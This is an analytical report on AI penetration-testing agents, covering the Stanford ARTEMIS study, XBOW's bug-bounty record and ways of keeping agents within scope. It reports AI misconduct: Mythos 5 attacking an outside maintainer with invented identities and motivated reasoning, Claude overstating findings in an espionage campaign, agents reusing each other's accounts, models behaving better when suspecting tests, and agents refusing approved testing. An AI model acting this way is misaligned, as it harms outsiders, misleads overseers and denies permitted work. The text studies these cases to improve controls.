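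Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. Several had found serious flaws in programs with hundreds of thousands of users, and one ran a testing firm. The professionals and the agents used the same kind of virtual machine and had the access of an ordinary student.

### A supervisor, its sub-agents and a triager

Lin and colleagues built a system called ARTEMIS for the study. It starts by writing a long, nested to-do list. A supervisor model works through the list and assigns tasks to sub-agents. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions for its task. When a scan finds something interesting, the supervisor can send a sub-agent to investigate while the others continue. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and averaged just under three.

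A third component, the triager, selects the findings that go into the report. It first checks that a finding makes sense, is within scope and isn't a duplicate, and then tries to reproduce it. If the finding fails either step, the triager sends the supervisor the reason. If it passes both, the triager rates its severity and writes it up.

ARTEMIS is also designed to keep agents from stopping too soon. When the supervisor signals that it has finished but time remains, the system summarises the session, clears the supervisor's memory and starts a new session. This let ARTEMIS run for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten.

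The system ran in two configurations, both using models that are now old. One used GPT-5 for everything, and the other rotated five supervisor models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the sub-agents.

### A score that rewards exploitation

Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity. Difficulty had two parts, each scored from 1 to 10: how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and how hard it was to exploit (E). Severity (W) was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding.

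- A weakness that the tester exploited scored D + E + W.
- A weakness that the tester only confirmed scored D − 0.2E + W.

A critical weakness with D = 2 and E = 5 was therefore worth 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed. Lin and colleagues chose this formula to reward technical skill, and they acknowledge that normal practice instead favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

The formula is a little odd for a live network, where a careful tester may choose not to exploit a weakness in case something breaks. It also affected the ranking, in which the professional with the highest severity score finished fourth, apparently because most of their findings were outdated programs that they identified but didn't exploit.

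### Second place, and seventh

The table shows the top three places, the lowest-ranked professional and all the agents that found anything.

| Place | Tester | Valid reports | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
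| 13 | Professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since the same configuration came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The finding that the GPT-5 configuration beat half the professionals is less robust, because it beat the fifth of them by only 0.2 points.

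The agents were much less accurate than the people. The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The two ARTEMIS runs submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server's reply carried a code that normally means success. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen.

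Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but the best individual found only 13. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, and nearly all the others appeared in only one or two people's reports. A client who hires a single tester, human or AI, can expect that tester to miss many weaknesses on a network this size.

### Three scaffolds with the same model

ARTEMIS, running on GPT-5, scored 53.2, nearly three times the 19.4 that the research agent CyAgent scored on the same model. OpenAI's Codex, also running on GPT-5, scored 38.6.

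Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles. It solved 48.6% with GPT-5, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. The two scaffolds would seem about equally good if compared only on puzzles.

Persistence probably explains some of the gap on the live network. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept starting new sessions. An agent has little reason to continue with a puzzle after finding the flag, but on a network of 8,000 machines there is always somewhere else to look. Lin and colleagues didn't try restarting Codex or CyAgent each time they stopped, which would have shown how much of ARTEMIS's advantage came from its design and how much from working longer.

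Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA, a multi-agent system for testing websites, refused the task. Incalmo, which had done well on its developers' simulated networks, stalled in early reconnaissance. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task graph, though the evidence is a single run.

The gap between the two ARTEMIS configurations is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the strength of the models, but the higher-scoring configuration also switched supervisor models between sessions, and each new model might find different things. CyAgent did only slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, so a large difference in ability between those two models is less likely to be the whole explanation.

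### What the agents missed, and what the people missed

Both ARTEMIS and the professionals scanned the network, picked a target, probed it and moved on. One professional noted a directory server to investigate later but never returned to it. ARTEMIS found the same kind of opening and followed it up at once.

ARTEMIS was less thorough because it worked quickly through many targets. After finding a weakness, it usually submitted the finding and moved on, while the best professionals tended to dig further to see what else the weakness would let them do. On one set of machines, ARTEMIS reported two minor misconfigurations but missed a critical weakness that let anyone take control of a Windows computer, though eight of the ten professionals found it.

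That weakness was also hard for ARTEMIS because exploiting it required a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS worked from a command line. Lin and colleagues expect agents that can use graphical interfaces to remove much of this disadvantage. Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS with an older server, whose management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open it. The professionals gave up on that server, but both ARTEMIS configurations got in.

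### Hints from people who knew the answer

Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS could have found the weaknesses it missed. They chose four that professionals had found and had the GPT-5 configuration look for each one at five levels of hint, with up to two hours per attempt.

| Hint | Target weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| High | 3 of 4 |
| Medium | 2 of 4 |
| Low | 2 of 4 |
| Background information only | 0 of 4 |
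| Name of the machine only | 1 of 4 |

ARTEMIS found all four weaknesses at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it has more difficulty recognising that a weakness might exist than exploiting it. Happe and colleagues' results with hints on single Linux machines also suggest this. However, ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each weakness at each hint level, and the results are uneven. It found the remote-control weakness with a medium hint and with only the machine's name, but not with the strongest hint. Lin and colleagues incorrectly say in their discussion that the medium and high hints worked.

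The people who gave these hints already knew the answer. Someone supervising an agent on a client's network can often say little more than "look harder at this machine". The equivalent hint worked in one of four attempts.

A supervisor could still help with another problem. In many of the failed attempts, ARTEMIS found a minor weakness on the right machine, submitted it, and moved on. A supervisor could tell it to keep examining that machine, even without knowing where the serious flaw was.

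### Is an agent cheaper than a person?

The ARTEMIS configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, almost equal to the average American penetration tester's salary. The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh.

Cost per valid finding is a rough but more useful comparison. Over ten hours, the GPT-5 configuration cost about $30 per valid finding and the other about $66. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, which at $60 an hour comes to about $87 per finding. Both configurations were therefore cheaper than the average professional, but the best professional, at $46, was cheaper than the configuration that came second.

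These figures exclude the cost of the person who watched the agent. If that person also costs $60 an hour, the second-placed configuration costs about $132 per valid finding. A company could save that money only by leaving the agent unwatched. Model prices and abilities have changed so much since 2025 that the dollar amounts are mainly of historical interest.

### Two watchers and three ways to stop

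A member of the research team watched every agent's actions in real time and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network for signs of trouble. The research team's monitors were computer science students with security experience, and the IT department had trained them.

They could stop a run in three independent ways: by killing the agent's program, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection. If the program had stopped responding to commands, a monitor could still have disconnected the machine.

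The rules put all systems outside the listed subnets off limits, including those of suppliers and cloud providers. They also prohibited trying to trick staff and doing anything likely to cause an outage, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts. The monitors saw no violations by people or agents. This is encouraging, but it covers only two long runs and a few much shorter ones, so a problem that occurs in one run in 20 would probably not have appeared.

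### What limits the comparison

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten professionals and one run of each agent are too few for meaningful statistical tests. If they had repeated the ARTEMIS runs, the second-placed configuration might easily have come first or fifth.

Participants also had at most ten hours of active work, spread over four days, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The short limit hurts people who leave a promising lead for the next day more than an agent that follows it up immediately. However, the winning professional had studied the outside of the network before the timed work began.

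The IT department knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that the network's defences would otherwise have blocked. This made the test easier for everyone, and may have helped the agents most if their scanning was noisier. That can't be determined from the study, because nobody was trying to catch them.

Lin and colleagues write in the appendix that they designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS's approach with that of one of the strongest professionals. If the ranked runs used this version, its designers had already seen how a good tester approached the same network. The researchers also tested a system they had built themselves, a common problem in this field. They have released the code, but the university fixed the weaknesses before publication, so nobody can repeat the comparison on the network as it was.

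### XBOW's thousand reports

XBOW's rise on HackerOne in 2025 involved far more targets than the Stanford study and far less outside scrutiny. Testers on the platform competed for rewards from many companies, each with its own rules about what outsiders may test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* is the company's account of nearly 1,060 reports, and Waisman (2025) adds in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system led the platform's global rankings by August.

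| What happened to the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Owner fixed the weakness | 130 |
| Owner accepted it but hadn't fixed it | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" | 209 |
| "Not applicable" | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

These categories add up to 1,044. Of the 886 reports with a decision, owners accepted 49%. A duplicate normally describes a real weakness that someone else reported first, so counting duplicates brings the share to 72%. XBOW says that many of the "informative" reports went to companies whose policies excluded that kind of weakness. If so, those reports may also have been accurate.

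In the same account, XBOW also claims that owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem, but its own figures contradict this. It lists severities for 885 reports from the last 90 days, including 54 critical ones. Those 885 reports are about twice the number that owners had accepted, so the severity counts must include many reports that owners had not accepted.

Still, the 130 weaknesses fixed on real companies' systems are better evidence of usefulness than any puzzle score. XBOW also found a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' widely used GlobalProtect product that affected more than 2,000 machines.

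The ranking is weaker evidence. XBOW can scan thousands of web applications at once, and the company chose targets likely to be worth the effort. A person who finds ten difficult flaws in one product may be a better tester and still rank lower. Reaching first place showed that the system could produce many acceptable reports, but not that it could find most of the weaknesses in any one client's system.

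Staff also reviewed every report before submission. XBOW says HackerOne's rules required this, while Mayoral-Vilches says a person was needed to filter out the AI's mistakes. The number of findings the reviewers rejected would settle this, but XBOW doesn't give it. One small clue is that XBOW's own team closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports after submitting them, so staff did catch errors, at least some of them late.

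Mayoral-Vilches writes that the published walkthroughs leave out the system's reasoning and the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't check how much it did alone. He wants complete logs that others can reproduce. Companies have good reasons to keep their weaknesses private, but XBOW could publish the number of rejected findings without exposing anyone.

XBOW also made a mistake about permission. It used language models and some manual work to interpret each company's rules, but still tested a company whose programme didn't allow automatic scanners. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the company removed XBOW from the programme.

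### Comparisons from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Stanford contest with 2026 models. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the closest study, by the security firms NetSPI and Synack. Between May and August 2026, the firms tested 22 combinations of models and scaffolds on five web applications with known weaknesses. They compared the results with 425 assessments by 88 people taking the firms' training programme. The applications, two of them private, were prepared targets, so the study is more like a benchmark than a test on a live network.

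The best model with the best scaffold found 44% of the known weaknesses, compared with 49% for entry-level testers. On average, people beat the open-source agents by 23 percentage points, and their lead grew from 22 points on easy weaknesses to 30 on moderate ones.

People and agents together did best on every application. On one application, experts and agents each found 23 of 26 known types of weakness, and together they found all 26. This is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show that a person makes the agent better, because two testers who miss different weaknesses will find more together than either would alone. A pair of human experts would have been a useful comparison.

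Agents also created work for people. One method that read an application's source code produced 87 findings, while the list of weaknesses had 32, leaving 55 for someone to check. Some of these may have been real weaknesses missing from the list, since the agents found problems the human testers overlooked.

NetSPI and Synack sell testing by people supported by AI, the approach their study recommends. Their results also predate AISI's December report on the Astra models. Those models' success against a hardened network makes it unlikely that the best agents still trail beginners. But that network was simulated, so neither study shows how the newest models would perform on a real client's systems.

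Companies with early access to strong models report much more impressive results. Epoch AI cites Palo Alto Networks' claim that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, which would be at least 17 times the usual pace. The figure measures effort, not how many weaknesses the models found or how many reports were wrong.

Tom's Hardware reports that in June 2026 a quotation spread online in which the head of the US National Security Agency said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The journalist who first reported the quotation then explained that it referred to an authorised internal exercise under specific simulated conditions, with Mythos working alongside other tools. An unnamed official gave a more modest account in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified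 US Government Systems, Official Says*, saying that Mythos found some weaknesses within hours but didn't necessarily exploit them in that time. Neither account includes a count of systems, attempts or errors, so neither can be compared with the Stanford results.

XBOW (2026) tested Mythos Preview both inside Claude Code and as the engine for its own agents. The Decoder reports that removing access to the live application reduced the model's performance more than removing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. This may be because an agent with live access can test an idea instead of having to predict the result. XBOW's business is testing running systems, so it benefits from this finding, but the finding fits how the Astra models worked on Zero Energy. XBOW also found that an agent running on the cheaper GPT-5.5 often did as well or better when it had more time.

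### Who did the work in a real attack

The best-documented division of labour on live networks comes from a criminal operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. None of the targets had given permission, so this wasn't penetration testing, but the work was similar enough to be informative.

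Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take.

People made these decisions quickly. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the AI worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person reviewed the work for five to 20 minutes. A reviewer can say yes or no in that time but can hardly check hours of work.

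The operation had approval gates much like those a careful testing firm might use, but they gave the attackers control over the AI and did nothing to protect the victims. Such gates protect a network's owner only if the person giving approval answers to that owner.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere, in which case the AI's true share of the work would be lower.

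## How is an agent kept within the limits of its authorisation?

A human tester who goes outside the scope can lose the contract or be arrested, as the two men in the Iowa courthouse were. Neither threat deters an agent, so its operator has to build the limits into its instructions or its environment.

Some limits work only if the model follows them. For example, an agent told to leave the payroll server alone can still connect to it if the agent misreads or disregards the instruction. A firewall that blocks the connection works whatever the model does.

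| Limit | What it does | Does it depend on the model's compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model what is in scope | Yes |
| Scope-checking controller | Compares each proposed action with the permitted systems and actions | No, if every action passes through it |
| Network isolation | Blocks connections to anything outside the test | No |
| Limited credentials | Give the agent only the access the test requires | No, though the agent may find more |
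| Approval gate | Holds an action until a person permits it | Only if the model decides when to ask |
| Logs | Record what the agent did | Only if the agent can edit them |
| Stop switch | Ends the run | Only if the agent has to respond to it |
| Clean-up | Removes accounts, files and changes left behind | Only if the agent does the cleaning |

An assistant needs the fewest of these limits because it has no connection to the client's network and the person at the keyboard can refuse any command. An autonomous system has nobody to refuse commands, so its operator must have the other limits working before the run starts. In a hybrid, code can check a task as it passes from the planner to the executor, and each component can be limited to the access its job requires. The planner, for instance, may not need a network connection.

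### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, gives the clearest evidence of what happens when an operator relies on agents to comply. It describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It had not forbidden the agents to use the connection for other purposes or to deceive people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the scope.

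Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet across ten of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who had nothing to do with the test, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent then tried to discredit Demir from another fake account. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm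 was narrowly prevented by people's vigilance, with no technical barrier in place if they had missed it.

The agents used a connection that AISI had given them for another purpose rather than breaking out of their test environment, so the incident is weak evidence of how well network isolation works. It does show how much AISI had been relying on the models to restrain themselves.

### What AISI and Anthropic concluded

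In October, both organisations published investigations of why the model behaved this way. AISI's is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the moment just before the attack, using a second system to generate realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. They then edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

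After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The written ban made a big difference, so explicit instructions are worth giving, but they aren't enough. Three in 25 is 12%, and with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would normally put the scope in the main instructions, where the model might follow it better.

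They describe the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning", meaning that it seemed to favour conclusions that would let it carry on. They identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in its answers about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

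An operator therefore can't rely on quizzing a model about the scope before a test. Mythos 5 could pass the quiz and then attack anyway, and five of the six other models in this experiment often did the same.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each with a specified target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main justification in its reasoning when it did not.

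| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

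Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly concluded that the attack wouldn't work, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is harder to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed them. Still, its instructions put those targets out of scope whether or not they were real.

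Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.

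Järviniemi and colleagues leave that question open. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested, but the newer Claude models raised it much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse on a client's network. Until someone can tell whether models behave well for that reason, a good score on this kind of test is a weak reason to loosen the limits that don't depend on the model's compliance.

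### Checking actions and connections

A scope-checking controller is the most direct of those limits. Before a test, the client's list of permitted machines and actions is converted into a form that ordinary code can read. The model must then submit each action as a structured request that names the target, the type of action and any credentials it will use. The code looks up the target's address, compares it with the permitted and forbidden lists, confirms that the action is allowed at that time, and refuses any request that fails these checks.

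If the client permits tests of 50 office machines between 8 pm and 6 am but forbids changing any files, the controller would let the agent scan one of those machines at midnight. It would reject the same scan at noon, a scan of any machine outside the 50, or a request to edit a file, however good the model's arguments.

Checking actions in code works best when the model has few kinds of action to choose from. Code can easily check any of Incalmo's five broad tasks. An agent with an open command line is much harder to check, because a command can start a program that contacts machines not named in the command. The 2026 version of PentestGPT checks each task against the scope before its executor starts, but a task only describes what the executor should do, so something else has to limit the commands.

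Network isolation covers much of this gap. A firewall outside the agent's machine filters the connections the agent actually makes, regardless of what it said it would do. But a firewall that filters only by destination can't tell a download from an upload to the same website. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, and the same connection also let them contact strangers. Copying the tools to a local server in advance would have removed the need for that connection.

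Isolation can also fail if nobody checks it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. An operator could catch this mistake before a run by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine.

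The false statement probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat every system they found as a permitted target. Anthropic doesn't consider this an excuse. It found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they would cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

A client's network is harder to isolate than a laboratory because its machines have to keep serving customers and exchanging data with suppliers. If the agent takes over a web server, it can make connections from there that a firewall around the agent's own machine won't block. The client's firewalls therefore have to enforce the scope too.

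None of these controls can correct a mistaken scope. In Iowa, the state authorised the testers to enter a courthouse that the county owned. A controller with that permission in its list would have allowed the entry.

### Credentials, logs and stopping

Limiting an agent's credentials restricts what it can do by mistake. The client might give it an ordinary employee's account that expires when the test ends. This is more complicated in penetration testing because finding more powerful credentials is part of the job. The scaffold can hold any password the agent finds and use it only on machines in scope, so that an administrator's password from the test network never reaches a supplier's login page.

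Logs help only if someone reads them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. It later searched a set of transcripts it had overlooked and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed until at least August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

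What the log records also matters. A record of network connections doesn't depend on how a model explains itself, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may miss an attack if the reasoning makes it sound legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues say that, for this reason, a monitor Anthropic ran after the fact would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's incidents. In AISI's recreated attacks, models considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

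UK AISI's security team discovered the July incident through network monitoring, which showed unusual data leaving a test machine. The stop switch worked well and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. Even in an hour, an agent that acts every 30 seconds could take 120 actions. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens. The people supervising ARTEMIS at Stanford could stop a run in seconds, but only because someone was watching the whole time.

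Clean-up took longer. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. This work should be done promptly, partly because other agents can use whatever remains. In July, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anyone running several agents needs the scaffold to record everything each agent creates at the time, because an agent asked later may give an incomplete list.

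### How much can one person review?

Approval gates take up people's time. If an agent proposes 400 actions during a test and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes three hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, or 20 actions, would take ten minutes.

The agent also has to wait for answers. If the reviewer takes five minutes to notice each request, 400 requests add 33 hours to the test, while 20 add less than two.

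The shorter review relies on the risk labels being right. If ten of the 400 actions are dangerous but only nine are labelled as such, the tenth will run without anyone reviewing it.

Reviewing every action avoids that problem in theory, but people stop reading. In Tang and colleagues' contest, users rejected fewer than 1% of their assistant's commands. At that rate, someone reviewing 400 actions would reject at most three, so at least seven of the ten dangerous ones would go through. With the short list, a more alert reviewer who stops nine in ten of the dangerous actions they see would let through only about two. On these figures, the short review would be worse only if the label missed more than two-thirds of the dangerous actions.

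The contest was low-stakes, so professionals may well be more careful. But in the espionage campaign Anthropic described, people working on live networks also approved hours of the AI's work within minutes.

The agent is a poor choice for assigning risk labels to its own actions. Mythos 5, for example, had wrongly concluded that its victim was part of the exercise, so it would presumably have labelled the attack as routine. Code can instead flag any action that changes data, uses an administrator's password, contacts a new machine or sends a message to a person. These rules can't identify an ordinary-looking server that runs the payroll, so the client has to mark such machines before the test.

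The reviewer can also check a random sample of the actions that the label passed. Adding 20 of the other 380 would double the review time to 20 minutes, and the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including the one dangerous action that the label missed. Over many tests, though, the reviewer could use these samples to estimate how often the label fails.

### A matrix of task and risk

Huang and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide where a person should step in. Their matrix plots types of task, ordered by complexity, against low, medium and high risk. Each cell contains a score for how much human involvement they recommend.

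The matrix is better than one rule for the whole test, but the evidence behind it is thin. Huang and colleagues say that high-risk tasks went with more human intervention. Their counts support this only in part:

| Task | Interventions, all six systems | Interventions per 100 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 29 | 23 |
| Password attacks | 33 | 41 |
| Exploiting known flaws | 17 | 33 |
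| After the break-in | 27 | 44 |
| Intercepting traffic | 0 | No interactions recorded |
| Web attacks | 29 | 31 |
| Active Directory | 32 | 29 |

Work after a break-in needed help at nearly twice the rate of reconnaissance, but password attacks needed it almost as often. Intercepting traffic, one of the paper's two examples of a high-risk task, had no recorded interventions.

More basically, such counts are a poor guide to how much oversight an agent needs, because they measure how often a system needed help, and an agent can wipe a database without help.

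A client also can't use a single score to decide what kind of human involvement to arrange. A stuck agent needs an expert who can suggest another approach, while an agent about to restart a hospital's server needs someone with the authority to refuse, who may know nothing about hacking. These may be different people, and the person with authority has to be available whenever the agent is running.

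### Text that misleads the agent

A penetration-testing agent spends much of its time reading text from machines it doesn't control. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath point out that whoever controls a target can therefore influence the agent. A web page, file name or error message might contain words intended for the model, which receives them through the same channel as ordinary results. The network's owner might plant such text as a defence, or an earlier intruder might plant it to turn the agent against someone else.

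The usual safeguards for chatbots don't suit agents well. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath say that those safeguards assume trusted input, human supervision, short exchanges and text-only output. An agent reads hostile material over a long run and acts directly on its conclusions.

Developers have made models harder to mislead in this way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result then recorded on Gray Swan's external test of resistance to planted instructions. The same model had the worst record in AISI's study, so resistance to planted instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its limits.

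Planted text could also be a false fact, such as a notice claiming that a neighbouring company's server belongs to the client. A model that refuses every planted command might still act on the notice and try to connect to the server. A controller with its own list of permitted addresses would reject the connection, because nothing the agent reads can change the list.

Designs that limit the damage from planted text generally keep the target's text away from the most powerful component. In Incalmo, code turns results into a structured record before the planning model sees them, so persuasive text is less likely to reach it. The fixed list of tasks also limits what a misled planner could request. PentestGPT's rule that evidence must match a tool's output exactly doesn't stop planted text, which is a genuine part of the output and would pass. Its separate scope check would still apply.

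Dividing the work among several models may reduce or increase the risk from planted text. A single agent with a command line can read a planted sentence and act on it directly. With several agents, the one that reads the page may have no power to act, but Rahul Dev T Y and Nath warn that shared memory and messages between agents create new routes for the text to spread. One agent's summary can carry the false notice to another agent, which cannot tell where it came from. Labelling every piece of text with its source would reduce this risk, as would giving each agent its own limits.

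### Who may use the strongest models

Whoever runs the agent is responsible for all of these limits, so model developers have started to restrict who that can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is open to everyone, but its safeguards block many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. In February 2026, OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies users' identities before giving them fuller access to its models' security abilities.

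The public models may frustrate legitimate testers outside these programmes. Anthropic says Fable's filters will continue to block some harmless work because it wanted a wide safety margin for a more capable model. However, Fable does let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. In Lin and colleagues' comparison at Stanford, Claude Code refused the task even though the university had approved the test.

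A model's refusals can't easily separate testers from criminals, since both ask for the same things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model the company evaluated, and refused malicious requests least often. Vetting helps by adding information about who is asking, which the request doesn't contain.

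Vetting the user does little to control the agent. Developers trust AISI, a government institute, enough to let it switch off their filters, but its agents still attacked outsiders.

Provider restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't refuse a user, monitor what the model does or withdraw it after an incident. Testing firms have good reasons to use these models, such as keeping a client's data on their own computers. The operator then has to supply every safeguard, including the monitoring that a provider might otherwise do.

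### Responsibility for what the agent does

Professional guidance on penetration testing holds named people responsible. The NIST guide's template for the rules of engagement includes a statement for the head of the testing team and a senior manager at the client to sign, confirming that they understand the test's scope and boundaries. The code of ethics of ISC2, which certifies security professionals, requires members to act legally and responsibly and to give clients competent service. Neither document makes an exception for work delegated to software.

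Criminal liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on what a person knew, and under the American statute on whether they acted intentionally. An operator whose agent accesses a server it isn't authorised to test may have neither known nor intended it, so a prosecutor might struggle to prove a crime. The server's owner could still sue, and the client could still claim that the testing firm broke its contract.

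UK AISI's response to the July incident is a reasonable model of accepting responsibility. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour, contacted the people affected and published what had gone wrong. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

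A testing firm could settle much of this by stating in the rules of engagement which model will run, which actions need approval, where the client's data will go, and who can stop the agent outside working hours. The rules should also require the firm to review the limits whenever it changes the model, because the client's acceptance of the earlier agent doesn't necessarily extend to the new one.
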